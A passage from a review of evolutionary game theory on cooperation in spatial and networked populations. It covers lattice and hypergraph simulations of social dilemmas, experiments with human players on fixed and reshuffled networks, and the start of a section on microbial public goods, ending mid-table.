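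Simulations of this kind began with the prisoner's dilemma. In *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos*, Nowak and May (1992) placed players on a square lattice, where each played with its eight neighbours and with itself. Against a cooperator, a cooperator earned 1 and a defector earned b > 1. Neither earned anything against a defector. The highest scorer among a site's occupant and its eight neighbours then took over the site. Cooperators could survive on the lattice, although defectors would always win under random mixing.

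The scores at the edges of clusters explain why. Along a straight edge, a cooperator meets six cooperators, including itself, and earns 6. The defector opposite it meets three and earns 3b, so cooperators advance if b is below 2. A defector at the corner of a block of defectors, however, meets five cooperators and earns 5b. No cooperator can earn more than 9, so defectors advance from corners if b is above 1.8. When b is between 1.8 and 2, both types keep invading each other and the pattern never settles, although the share of cooperators stays near 32%.

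Compact clusters help cooperators because they have short boundaries for their size. Hauert's online tutorial EvoLudo shows such clusters on a lattice where cooperators only just survive. If the cost of cooperating rises further, the benefit of clustering becomes too small and cooperators die out.

For some years, many researchers took this as evidence that space generally promotes cooperation. Hauert and Doebeli (2004) challenged that view in *Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game*. In this game, a snowdrift blocks two drivers. Both gain b if either of them clears the road, and they split the cost c if both shovel. A driver does best to shovel if the other won't and to stay in the car if the other will. Cooperators therefore persist under random mixing and settle at a share of 1 − c/(2b − c).

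Hauert and Doebeli found fewer cooperators on lattices than in well-mixed populations over a wide range of costs. When the cost was high relative to the benefit, cooperators disappeared from the lattice, although some would have survived in a well-mixed population.

Cooperators in the snowdrift game form thin, branching clusters. If each player has four neighbours, a lone cooperator among defectors earns 4(b − c) and each defector beside it earns b, so the cooperator can spread if b is more than about 1.33c. But a defector in the gap between two branches earns b from each side, which makes it harder to displace. Clusters therefore tend to grow at their tips, and the resulting branches expose many cooperators to defectors.

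Weak selection can produce a similar effect. The table applies pair approximation to the snowdrift game, with four neighbours per player and pairwise comparison.

| Benefit relative to cost (b/c) | Cooperators, well-mixed | Cooperators, network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 17% | 0% |
| 1.25 | 33% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | 80% | 100% |

The network reduces cooperation when cooperators would be a minority under random mixing and increases it when they would be a majority, so "often inhibits" is a better summary than "inhibits". The same pattern appeared earlier for public goods with discounting, where the network made it harder for rare cooperators to spread but easier for full cooperation to resist defectors. The prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game differ in how a player should respond to a cooperating neighbour, and this difference matters more than whether the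 players are on a lattice.

### Public-goods games on lattices

*Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games* (Szabó and Hauert, 2002) reports simulations on square lattices with between 400 and 2,000 players per side. Players belonged to groups of five, but for simplicity each earned its payoff only from the group centred on itself. Cooperators survived once r exceeded 4.526, compared with a threshold of 5 under random mixing.

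Just above this threshold, Szabó and Hauert saw isolated colonies of cooperators that wandered at random, sometimes merging or splitting. The share of cooperators rises continuously from zero, roughly with the square root of the distance above the threshold, so quadrupling that distance only about doubles the share.

Pair approximation predicted that cooperators would survive from r = 2.694, which is far too low. Szabó and Hauert attribute the error to patterns involving more than two players. Pair approximation gives the exact threshold for a four-neighbour lattice under weak selection, but that is little evidence of its accuracy when payoffs strongly influence copying.

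Overlapping groups lower the survival threshold further. In *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó, 2009), each player adds up its payoffs from all five of its groups. The thresholds of 3.74 and 5.49 come from this setup. Under weak selection, however, the threshold is 5 whether players count one group or all five.

Under strong selection, cooperators can survive at values of r too low for them to take over. We can see why by comparing a cooperator with an adjacent defector. Along a straight edge between a large block of each type, the cooperator's five groups contain 18 contributions in total, while the defector's contain 7. Each of the 11 extra contributions is worth r/5 to the cooperator, which contributes 5 in total to its groups, so it earns more than the defector if r exceeds 25/11, or about 2.3. The next table gives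 this threshold for several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Cooperators earn more than adjacent defectors if r exceeds |
|---|---|
| One player surrounded by the other type | 8.3 |
| Two-by-two block surrounded by the other type | 4.2 |
| Diagonal edge between large blocks | 2.8 |
| Straight edge between large blocks | 2.3 |

The values are the same whichever type is surrounded. At r = 4, cooperators with a long edge can therefore advance, although a lone cooperator soon switches to defection. At r = 5.2, a lone defector among cooperators still earns more than its neighbours, so small groups of defectors keep forming even though larger ones shrink. Random copying constantly roughens edges and isolates players, which is why the simulated thresholds fall between the extremes in the table.

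Szolnoki and colleagues varied the randomness of copying. When copying was almost random, the threshold returned to r = G, as the weak-selection theory predicts. As they reduced the randomness, cooperators in groups of five survived at lower and lower values of r. In two-player games on the same lattice, an intermediate amount of randomness was best for cooperation, and the threshold returned to r = G at both extremes.

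They attribute the difference to shared groups, which effectively link players who aren't neighbours, so public-goods games behave as if the lattice had triangles. A honeycomb lattice and a random network with four neighbours per player gave the same pattern. On a triangular lattice, which already has triangles, reducing randomness helped cooperators in both two-player games and groups of seven.

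Larger groups also widened the range of coexistence. When r is divided by group size, cooperators on the square lattice survived at a lower value in groups of five than in pairs, but needed a slightly higher value to eliminate defectors. Whether larger groups seem to help cooperation therefore depends on whether a study measures cooperators' survival or their takeover.

Empty sites can also help cooperation. On a full triangular lattice with groups of seven, cooperators die out when r falls below about 4.55, but they can survive at a lower r if some sites are empty, according to *Percolation threshold determines the optimal population density for public cooperation* (2012). Cooperation does best when the population is just dense enough for occupied sites to form a connected network across the lattice. The gaps probably limit how many cooperators a defector can reach, while the connections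 still let successful cooperators spread.

A more productive public good does not always lead to more cooperation. *Cooperation and competition between pair and multi-player social games in spatial populations* (2021) describes lattices on which some players favour the prisoner's dilemma and others the public-goods game. Over part of its range, increasing r eliminated the cooperators, probably because r was then high enough for players who favour the public-goods game to displace the others, but too low for cooperation to survive in that game alone. Cooperation recovered only at very high values of r.

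Letting players stay out of the game is better for cooperation. Szabó and Hauert added loners, who refuse to join a group and instead take a small fixed income of 1. Defectors invade cooperators, loners invade defectors, and cooperators invade loners, so all three persist in moving waves for r between 2 and about 4.6. Without loners, defectors take over completely in almost all of this range. But loners only limit the spread of defectors and do not lead to full cooperation.

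### How long cooperation takes

On a lattice, cooperation often falls at first and recovers later. It falls because simulations usually start with players at random positions, so cooperators have no more cooperators around them than defectors do. In the linear game on a square lattice, a cooperator then benefits on average from only three more contributions than a neighbouring defector, because they share two groups. At r = 4, the cooperator earns on average 2.6 less than its neighbour.

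Defectors spread quickly at first and eliminate most of the scattered cooperators. The cooperators who remain are mostly in clusters that formed by chance. Once defectors have few cooperators left nearby to exploit, many of their groups produce nothing, and the clusters of cooperators start to expand. Someone who stopped the simulation while cooperation was still falling would conclude that the lattice harms cooperation, even at an r where cooperators eventually do well.

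This early fall also makes small simulations unreliable. If a lattice is too small, it may contain no cluster large enough to survive, and cooperators die out even though a larger lattice would sustain them. Perc and colleagues recommend lattices of 200 to 1,600 players per side to avoid accidental extinctions. The larger sizes are for conditions that produce large patterns or bring cooperators close to extinction.

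In these simulations, each time step gives every player one chance, on average, to pass on its strategy. A population typically needs between 10,000 and a million steps to settle. Simulations with a third strategy can take longer. In *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game* (2010), where some cooperators also reward others for contributing, some populations needed ten million steps on lattices of up to 5,000 players per side.

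Researchers ran their simulations this long to be sure of the final state, and cooperation may become common much earlier. The run lengths still suggest caution about applying the results to people. If everyone reconsidered their strategy once a week, 10,000 steps would take about 190 years, and few social networks would stay the same for that long. For bacteria that divide every half hour, 10,000 generations would take about seven months.

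Populations that behave as if well-mixed can settle much faster. For the linear game, *Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks* (Alvarez-Rodriguez et al., 2021) derives a settling time that grows with the logarithm of population size and is inversely proportional to the distance between r and the threshold. Increasing the population from a thousand to a million only doubles this time, while moving r from 10% below the threshold to 1% below makes it about ten times as long.

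### Uneven networks and uneven groups

In the exact theory for weak selection, making links more unequal eventually hindered cooperation. Earlier simulations with strong selection had suggested almost the opposite. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2008), in *Social diversity promotes the emergence of cooperation in public goods games*, studied networks in which a few players have far more neighbours than the rest. According to Perc and colleagues' summary, cooperators could take over these networks completely at values of r too low for any cooperation to emerge on regular networks.

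Part of the advantage comes from how much cooperators contribute. A player with nine neighbours belongs to ten groups, so if it contributes c to each, it gives up 10c in total. Santos and colleagues also considered cooperators with a fixed budget, who divide a single c among all their groups. The player with nine neighbours then contributes only c/10 per group and c in total, the same as any other cooperator. Well-connected players, or hubs, therefore give up much less by cooperating under a fixed budget.

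Hubs can then spread cooperation because many players can copy them. A hub's payoff rises when its neighbours copy its cooperation but falls when they copy its defection, because its groups then produce less. A defecting hub is therefore open to replacement by a cooperator. This feedback depends on strong selection and on hubs adding up payoffs from many groups. Wang and Su's main calculations for uneven networks assumed weak selection and averaged payoffs, so hubs had much less opportunity to earn more than other players.

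However, uneven networks also have groups of uneven size. When every player forms a group with its neighbours, hubs organise much larger groups than other players do, and contributors to these larger groups get back much less of what they put in. *Evolutionary Games defined at the Network Mesoscale* (2010) points out that most studies had assumed that groups form this way, without evidence about real groups.

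Gómez-Gardeñes, Vilone and Sánchez (2011), in *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities*, simulated populations of 5,000 in which all groups were the same size, with three, four or five members. In some populations, players joined groups at random, so most belonged to similar numbers of groups. In others, players who already belonged to many groups were more likely to join new ones, which produced hubs. The average number of groups per player was the same in both.

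Most simulations started with roughly equal numbers of cooperators and defectors and ran for about 50,000 rounds before cooperation was measured. The next table shows how hubs changed the results under three copying rules. It expresses r relative to group size, so cooperation under random mixing requires a value above 1.

| Copying rule | Cooperators pay c in every group | Cooperators divide c among their groups |
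|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random partner and copy only if it earned more | Cooperation starts near 0.5 with or without hubs but then grows more slowly with hubs | Cooperation starts near 0.2 with hubs and 0.5 without, but networks without hubs do better at high r in groups of four or five |
| Choose a partner in proportion to its payoff | No difference | Cooperation starts somewhat earlier with hubs |
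| Copy the most successful partner if it earned more | Cooperation starts near 0.5 in both but reaches 100% sooner without hubs | Cooperation starts near zero with hubs but reaches 100% sooner without them |

When cooperators contributed to every group, hubs never helped cooperation. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues conclude that the advantage found earlier for uneven networks under this rule came from unequal groups combined with unequal numbers of contacts. When cooperators had a fixed budget, hubs made cooperation start at a lower r, so the original finding partly holds. But hubs often made full cooperation harder to reach, because cooperators and defectors could coexist around them.

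With or without hubs, cooperation started at about half the r that random mixing requires, so the results don't show that structure itself is unhelpful. The study casts doubt on the additional advantage of having a few very well-connected players.

In groups of three, cooperation that starts at a relative value of 0.2 starts at r = 0.6. Contributing reduces a group's total payoff when r is below 1, so hubs may be spreading a behaviour that makes everyone worse off. Researchers who count cooperators without checking whether r exceeds 1 can mistake this for a success.

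Chance and starting positions also mattered. When players copied their most successful partner on networks with hubs, each population quickly reached either full cooperation or full defection over a range of r, in roughly equal numbers of runs. Cooperators therefore made up about half the population on average, the same share as at the start. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues suspect that the hubs' initial strategies determined which outcome a population reached.

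### Simulations on hypergraphs

Hypergraphs are another way to separate groups from contacts. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues simulated 1,000 players in groups of two to five. At each update, one player chose one of its groups at random and compared its own average payoff with that of the group's highest earner.

When all groups were the same size and players joined them at random, the results were close to those for a well-mixed population, and became closer as the number of groups increased. When there were only just enough groups to connect everyone, cooperators could survive somewhat below r = G, probably because parts of the population were isolated enough to protect small clusters of cooperators. Random hypergraphs are therefore a useful baseline, though they describe sparse populations less well than dense ones.

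Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues then concentrated membership among a few hubs while keeping the total number of groups fixed. In the most unequal hypergraphs, the threshold rose back towards r = G, so hubs reduced the small advantage that sparse structure had given cooperators. They explain that hubs connect regions that would otherwise be partly isolated, which exposes clusters of cooperators to defectors.

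Llabrés and colleagues found the opposite in a nonlinear game. In the simulations described earlier, where pairs had discounting and groups of three had synergy, results on regular hypergraphs matched those under random mixing. On scale-free hypergraphs, where a few players belong to many more groups than the rest, cooperation started at a lower r. Both kinds of hypergraph had the same average numbers of pairs and groups of three per player, so density can't explain the difference.

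Their game differed from Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues' in several ways, perhaps most importantly in that players added up their payoffs instead of averaging them. A cooperating hub in many productive groups can then earn far more than anyone around it, and its neighbours are likely to copy it. Averaging removes this advantage. Testing this explanation would require running both games on the same hypergraphs and changing only how players combine payoffs.

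Hubs also allowed the same r to lead to different outcomes. On the scale-free hypergraphs that Llabrés and colleagues simulated, a population could end in full defection, full cooperation or one of two different mixtures, depending on the starting share of cooperators and on chance. In a well-mixed population with the same payoffs, rare cooperators spread above r = 2.18 and take over above 2.67, with a single stable mix between the two values. Averaging the share of cooperators across runs would hide the different outcomes on hypergraphs, so Llabrés and colleagues identified each lasting state separately, using 100 runs per hypergraph and starting share.

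Where the cooperators started also mattered in simulations that began with 5% of the population cooperating. Full cooperation required a much lower r when the initial cooperators were the players in the most groups, but a higher r than in a well-mixed population when they were the players in the fewest groups. The same network can therefore help or hinder cooperation compared with random mixing, even with the same payoffs and number of initial cooperators.

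Cooperation benefited most when the players who belonged to many pairs also belonged to many groups of three. This overlap lets these hubs combine earnings from both types of game. The effect was strongest in the most unequal hypergraphs. Using different players as hubs for the two types of game had little effect on the threshold. However, all these comparisons began with cooperators on the hubs, so they describe favourable conditions and don't show what would happen if cooperators appeared at random.

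### How much mixing removes the effect

Real populations often fall between a fixed network and random mixing, because people change jobs and cells drift. Researchers can gradually add such movement to simulations and record when the benefits of structure disappear.

Complete mixing has the effect theory predicts. In *Cooperation in regular lattices* (2022), constantly randomising interactions while keeping group size fixed broke up clusters of cooperators. Populations then reached either full defection or full cooperation, and cooperators survived only if r exceeded G. Connecting every player to every other, which also puts the whole population in a single group, eliminated cooperation throughout the range studied.

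Duh, Gosak and Perc (2020), in *Mixing protocols in the public goods game*, studied cases between structured and well-mixed populations on a square lattice. They mixed players either with their nearest neighbours or with players anywhere on the lattice, and varied how often this happened. Both kinds of mixing produced well-mixed results when frequent enough, but nearest-neighbour mixing had to be more frequent. The two differed most at intermediate frequencies, and hardly at all when mixing was very rare or very common.

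Distance explains much of this difference. A player that moves one site at a time in random directions needs about 100 moves to get ten sites away, whereas a single random exchange can take it across the whole population. Local movement therefore leaves a cooperator near its cluster for some time, while a few long-distance moves can carry defectors into many clusters at once. To judge whether a real population is well-mixed, one needs to know both how often individuals move and how far they go between chances to copy someone.

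Duh and colleagues also found that the average size of cooperator clusters grows almost exponentially with the share of cooperators. The relationship was nearly the same whether they increased cooperation by raising r, mixing less often or mixing more locally, so cluster size is a poor guide to why cooperation is succeeding.

Mixing also reduces cooperation on uneven networks, where some players have many more neighbours than others. In *Public goods games on random hyperbolic graphs*, Duh, Gosak and Perc used networks that share this and several other features with real ones. More uneven networks supported more cooperation, but mixing reduced it on all of them, whether it favoured similar or dissimilar players.

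Changing groups without moving can have a different effect. Miszczak (2025), in *Cooperation in public goods game on square lattices with agents changing interaction*, lets some players choose new co-players after each update, either from nearby sites or from the whole population. Limited switching helped cooperation, but switching by a large share of players harmed it. Players in this model already had groups of different sizes and membership, so it did not start from the standard lattice that Duh and colleagues disturbed. A few players who change groups may carry successful strategies to new places, but if many switch, cooperators would have no stable groups to build on.

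## Experiments with people

In most experiments with people, fixed networks have produced no more cooperation than random regrouping. Fixed networks have produced more when cooperation brought large benefits and players had few neighbours. The reason is less clear, because people often respond to their neighbours' earlier choices, whereas the models assume that they copy neighbours who earn more.

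### A public-goods game on five networks

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, recruited 152 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Each game had 24 players, connected in a network where everyone had five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. Every contributed point returned 0.4 points to the contributor and 0.4 to each neighbour, so r was 2.4 for groups of six. Players earned only from the group centred on themselves. They saw how much their neighbours contributed but not how much those neighbours earned.

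Suri and Watts ran 23 games on five networks, with three to eight games on each. The networks ranged from four separate groups of six, where all of a player's neighbours were linked to each other, to a random network where few of them were. Contributions fell similarly on all five, with no significant differences between networks in any round. With so few games per network, the experiment could have missed a small effect of network structure, but probably not a large one.

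Cassar had earlier reported significant differences between network shapes in an experiment with networks of 18 players. Suri and Watts argue that almost all the difference was already present in the early rounds. Groups that start with high contributions tend to stay high, so treating every round as independent evidence exaggerates the effect of the network.

To find out why the network's shape made no difference, the researchers replaced four players in each network with computer players that contributed either everything or nothing in every round. People contributed more when the computer players contributed everything and less when they contributed nothing, a pattern known as conditional cooperation. Triangles made neighbours behave more alike, but this reinforced low contributions as well as high ones.

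Generosity also failed to spread. When Suri and Watts placed the full contributors in adjacent pairs, people two steps away contributed slightly less than people in the same positions did in games without computer players. People next to two full contributors gave more than people next to none, but less than people next to one. Suri and Watts suggest that too much generosity nearby tempts people to take advantage of it.

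Theory based on imitation doesn't predict much cooperation on any of these networks. Contributing a point costs a player 0.6 and gives five neighbours 0.4 each, so this is a donation game with a benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, of about 3.3. For a connected regular network of N players under death-birth updating, the meeting-time method gives the exact condition

b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2)

This condition approaches the simpler rule b/c > k as the network grows. For 24 players with five neighbours each, b/c must exceed 7.9, more than twice the ratio in the experiment. The condition doesn't include clustering, so the theory predicts the same threshold for all three connected networks. The two networks made of separate parts are even less favourable to cooperation. Isolated groups of 12 need a ratio above 25, and no ratio is high enough in isolated groups of six.

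### Fixed and reshuffled neighbours

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, compared a fixed network directly with random regrouping. They divided 400 students into groups of 16 and placed each group on a four-by-four lattice that wrapped around at its edges. Students played a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours for 25 rounds, choosing one action for all four. For each neighbour, they earned:

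- 30 cents if both cooperated
- 10 cents if both defected
- 40 cents for defecting against a cooperator
- nothing for cooperating with a defector

Neighbours stayed the same throughout in 15 groups, while in the other ten everyone moved to a random position after each round. Cooperation started at 70.0% with fixed neighbours and 70.6% with reshuffled ones, then declined similarly in both.

A reanalysis by Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, found median earnings of €15.40 with fixed neighbours and €15.00 with reshuffled ones. Each player would have earned €30 if everyone had cooperated and €10 if everyone had defected.

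The reshuffled groups differed slightly from a large well-mixed population. With only 16 players, any two had a 4 in 15 chance of being neighbours in a given round, so they met about every four rounds on average. This may have allowed some reciprocity, though players could not know whom they would meet next.

Small lattices also leave little room for clusters. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) therefore placed 169 volunteers on a single 13-by-13 lattice, each with eight neighbours. In the game with each neighbour, a player earned 7 cents if both cooperated, 10 cents for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing if the neighbour defected.

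The same people played for 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 with reshuffled neighbours, then 58 with fixed neighbours again. Cooperation began above 50% in the first part and fell for about 25 rounds before levelling off. It stayed around 20% throughout the reshuffled part. When neighbours became fixed again, it rose to 32% but soon fell back. Cooperation settled at about the same level in all three parts.

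The brief recovery suggests people saw a reason to try cooperating with neighbours they would meet again. But because everyone played the parts in the same order, experience could also have affected the results. Grujić and colleagues think players had learned to use a more definite strategy by the third part.

The largest of these experiments tested whether having a few well-connected players increases cooperation, as some simulations of uneven networks had suggested. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) conclude in *Heterogeneous Networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoners Dilemma* that population structure neither raises nor lowers human cooperation much. The participants were 1,229 final-year pupils from 42 high schools in the Spanish region of Aragón, according to *Gender Differences in Cooperation*.

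Of these, 625 played on a 25-by-25 lattice with four neighbours each. The other 604 played on an uneven network with an average of about three neighbours. Payoffs were in the same proportions as on the 13-by-13 lattice, and players did not know in advance how many rounds there would be. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) reports that cooperation fell from about 60% to about 35% on both networks. Each network had only one population, so the experiment provides many individual decisions but only two independent outcomes.

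### When fixed networks help

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) argue that most earlier experiments found no benefit from network structure because the payoff from cooperation was too small. They tested the b/c > k rule.

In their first experiment, 109 people at Yale played 50 rounds in groups of about eight. Players sat on a virtual ring with one neighbour on each side (k = 2). Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 60 (b/c = 6). In seven sessions, players kept their positions, and cooperation stayed high without a significant decline. In the other six, players changed positions every round and cooperation fell. The difference in the second half of the game was statistically significant, but not strongly so (P = 0.039).

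The second experiment had 1,163 participants, recruited online, with about 24 on each ring. Players had two, four or six neighbours, and the benefit-to-cost ratio was 2, 4 or 6, giving nine combinations. Each combination had four sessions of 15 rounds, and players did not know when the game would end. Only three combinations satisfied b/c > k: two neighbours with a ratio of 4 or 6, and four neighbours with a ratio of 6.

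Across these three combinations, cooperation dropped at first but then stabilised. In the other six, it was still falling in the second half of the game. Cooperation also declined when Rand and colleagues ran the three favourable combinations with reshuffled positions.

The assortment that the theory relies on also developed in the fixed networks with b/c > k, where cooperators had a clearly higher share of cooperating neighbours than defectors did. Defectors in these networks no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Neither result held when b/c was at or below k.

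A later experiment by Li, Jusup and colleagues, in *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments*, also supports the claim that fixed networks can help cooperation. Hokkaido University's *Is punishment as effective as we think?* reports that, over 50 rounds, defectors prevailed when partners changed every round, but a cluster of cooperators survived when partners stayed the same. Letting players punish each other did not increase cooperation further.

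*Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) provides the most direct challenge. Grujić and Lenaerts placed 144 people on nine four-by-four lattices for 50 rounds. With each neighbour, a player earned 5 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 6 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. These payoffs give a b/c of 5, which is higher than the number of neighbours each player had, 4. Grujić and Lenaerts expected 45% to 60% cooperation based on the earlier results, but it fell from about 50% to between 30% and 40%, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators.

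They suggest that the b/c > k rule may need revising. But the rule applies to large networks. On a regular network of 16 players with four neighbours each, the exact threshold is 7, which b/c in their experiment didn't exceed. The experiment also had no reshuffled groups for comparison, so it can't show whether the fixed lattice helped cooperation.

The table applies the exact condition to all these experiments. Where the payoffs don't reduce to a single benefit and cost, it uses the equivalent ratio that Rand and colleagues calculate from the four payoffs.

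| Experiment | Players per network | Neighbours (k) | b/c or equivalent | Exact threshold | Stable, high cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and Watts | 24 | 5 | 3.3 | 7.9 or more | no |
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | no |
| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 8 | 5.7 | 8.7 | no |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | no |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | about 8 | 2 | 6 | 2.9 | yes |
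| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | yes |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | no |

The exact condition matches every result except the one from the large Spanish lattice. This exception matters because that experiment was the closest in size to the populations the theory describes. Rand and colleagues point out that it had only one lattice, and they suggest that teenagers may experiment more than older players. Random experimentation breaks up clusters of cooperators and raises the ratio needed for cooperation.

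The match is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the two "yes" rows for the online experiment come from a single pooled test, and the condition assumes weak selection and death-birth updating, neither of which describes people well.

### How people change strategy

Imitation is hard to detect in these experiments. In the first rounds of Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, 62% of choices matched the action of the highest earner among a player and their neighbours. This figure later rose, but as Grujić, Röhl and colleagues point out, the highest earner was almost always a defector, so players who defected for other reasons also seemed to be imitating.

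To correct for this, researchers can shuffle the players' positions while keeping each player's sequence of actions, which shows how many matches chance alone would produce. On the 13-by-13 lattice, Grujić and colleagues found no more matches than expected by chance, and no player who filled in a questionnaire reported copying the most successful neighbour. In the data from the four-by-four lattices, matches were slightly more common than chance would predict, and the difference was statistically significant.

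People also switch strategies when none of their neighbours uses the other one. In Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 28% of the time, though only 45 such situations were recorded. At that rate, a cooperator and its four neighbours would all keep cooperating for another round only about 19% of the time, so clusters could hardly last. When Traulsen and colleagues simulated imitation with this much random switching, the results were almost the same whether neighbours were fixed or reshuffled.

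How often cooperators switch to defection may depend on whether b/c exceeds k. Rand and colleagues found that cooperators with only cooperating neighbours defected 14.1% of the time when b/c was at or below k, but 5.1% of the time when it was above k. At 5.1%, five neighbouring cooperators would all continue cooperating about 77% of the time. They calculate that this much switching raises the required ratio from 2 to 3.35 for two neighbours and from 4 to 4.99 for four. The combinations they tested with b/c above k still meet these thresholds, but the margin is small with four neighbours. Small network size alone raises the four-neighbour threshold to about 5.5, so the two effects together might push it above the ratio of 6 that they used.

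Most players on the 13-by-13 lattice fitted a pattern that Grujić and colleagues call moody conditional cooperation. After cooperating, they were more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours had cooperated. After defecting, they were no more likely to cooperate when many neighbours had, and were sometimes less likely to. In the first part of the experiment, 125 of the 169 players behaved this way and 41 always or mostly defected. By the third part, these numbers were 91 and 69.

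Moody conditional cooperation could explain why structure often makes no difference. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) modelled a population of moody conditional cooperators and players who always cooperated or always defected. The level of cooperation was the same on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. Players in this model react only to actions, so a cluster of cooperators doesn't spread just because its members earn more.

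People do pay some attention to earnings if they can see them, however. Grujić and Lenaerts showed neighbours' earnings to 80 of their participants and hid them from the other 64. Cooperation was similar in both groups, but players who could see earnings responded more strongly to differences in them. According to their fitted model, players switched about 29% of the time when there was no difference in earnings. A gap of ten points raised this to about 35% if earnings were hidden and 44% if they were visible. (The most a player could earn in a round was 24.)

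Grujić and Lenaerts interpret this as evidence of imitation, but note that players might instead be reacting emotionally to inequality. Their analysis also treats each decision as independent evidence, although each person made 50 decisions and influenced their neighbours. Their statistical tests therefore underestimate the uncertainty.

Habit seems to have mattered more than neighbours' actions or earnings. In another of their models, people who had cooperated in the previous round were about 35 percentage points more likely to cooperate again, while each cooperating neighbour raised the probability by less than three points.

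### Imitation or reciprocity

The b/c > k rule is derived from death-birth updating, but Grujić and Lenaerts think their participants behaved more like players using pairwise comparison, which never favours cooperation in a donation game on a regular network under weak selection. If people do imitate in this way, the rule's success is more puzzling.

Rand and colleagues suggest an explanation that doesn't need imitation. When b/c exceeds k, one cooperating neighbour covers the whole cost of cooperating. With two neighbours and a ratio of 6, a player spends 20 points and gets back 60 from a single cooperator. With six neighbours and a ratio of 4, a player spends 60 and gets back only 40. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would therefore keep cooperating with just one cooperating neighbour in the first case, but would need two in the second.

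Reciprocity between neighbours is another possible explanation. Reshuffling players breaks up clusters, but it also stops players from rewarding or punishing the same people in later rounds. Rand and colleagues reply that neighbours also stayed the same when b/c was at or below k, and cooperation still declined. This shows that repeated contact is not enough by itself, but reciprocity could still matter. It should also work better when cooperation is more valuable and players have fewer neighbours. Players in these games can't single out one neighbour, so someone with six neighbours who stops cooperating in response to one defector also punishes the other five.

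A better test would compare rings with isolated groups in which all members are neighbours, using the same high b/c and number of neighbours in both. Imitation theory predicts that cooperation can spread on the ring but never in the isolated groups. Reciprocity should work at least as well in the isolated groups, because all of a player's neighbours also interact with one another. Suri and Watts compared such groups with other networks, but their b/c was too low for imitation theory to predict cooperation on any of them.

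Imitation may also be a poor strategy outside the laboratory. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* argues that copying is less plausible when people interact with different co-players, because what works for one person may not work for another. Its model lets players revise their strategies without copying each other. Neighbours on a real network usually have different contacts, so a player may learn little from a neighbour's success.

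### Rare synergistic groups remain untested

None of these experiments tests Zhu and colleagues' prediction that networks hinder cooperation when few groups are synergistic, because none included synergy, discounting or a threshold number of contributors. Suri and Watts used a linear public good, and the others used two-player games.

The predicted harm would be hard to detect in a typical experiment. In Zhu and colleagues' main comparison, the tipping points with 30% synergistic groups were 67% and 69% cooperation. Human groups usually start with 50% to 70% of members cooperating, so most would start below both tipping points. With 20% synergistic groups, random mixing did better only if cooperation started above 95%. Even if an experimenter arranged such a start, the 5% of cooperators who switch spontaneously in favourable conditions could push cooperation below that level within a round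 or two.

The predicted benefit of networks would be easier to test, because with half the groups synergistic the tipping points were much further apart, at 34% under random mixing and 18% on the network. An experimenter could use computer players to start cooperation at about a quarter of the population, then let people take over the computer players' positions. Zhu and colleagues' model predicts that cooperation would then spread on the network but die out under random regrouping. These predictions assume a large population, weak selection and pairwise comparison, so a negative result could mean either that people don't update their strategies this way or that the networks were too small.

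## Experiments with microbes

Experiments with microbes match the models more closely than experiments with people do. Genes determine whether a cell contributes to a public good, so its descendants inherit its strategy. Researchers can create a defector by deleting a single gene. They can keep a population well mixed by shaking it in liquid, or give it structure by letting it grow undisturbed on a gel.

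Most of these experiments use two public goods mentioned earlier, yeast's invertase and the iron-gathering molecules (siderophores) of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Biologists often use "producers" for cells that release such goods and "cheats" for cells that don't.

Structure has helped producers in many experiments, but in some swarming bacteria it has helped the cheats. Some shaken cultures also sustain producers. Moving cells from a flask to a gel changes who their neighbours are, and it can also change how far the public good spreads, how crowded the cells are and how much they cooperate.

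### Why producers survive in shaken yeast

Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden found in 2009 that yeast cells that produce invertase coexist with cheats in shaken cultures, even though a producer takes up only about 1% of the sugar it releases. If growth rose in proportion to sugar, producers would die out unless the total growth gained from their invertase was more than 100 times the growth they lost by making it. According to the review *Bottom-Up Approaches to Synthetic Cooperation in Microbial Communities*, the cheats lacked the invertase gene, SUC2, while the producers needed the nutrient histidine, which let the researchers adjust the producers' relative fitness.

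The two types can coexist because the benefits are discounted, meaning that extra sugar adds little to growth once sugar is plentiful. *Asymmetric migration decreases stability but increases resilience in a heterogeneous metapopulation* (Limdi, Pérez-Escudero and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model of this effect. The table uses the paper's values to give growth rates as a percentage of the maximum, before subtracting the growth lost to making invertase.

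| Producers per microlitre | Cheats' growth | Producers' growth |
|---|---|---|
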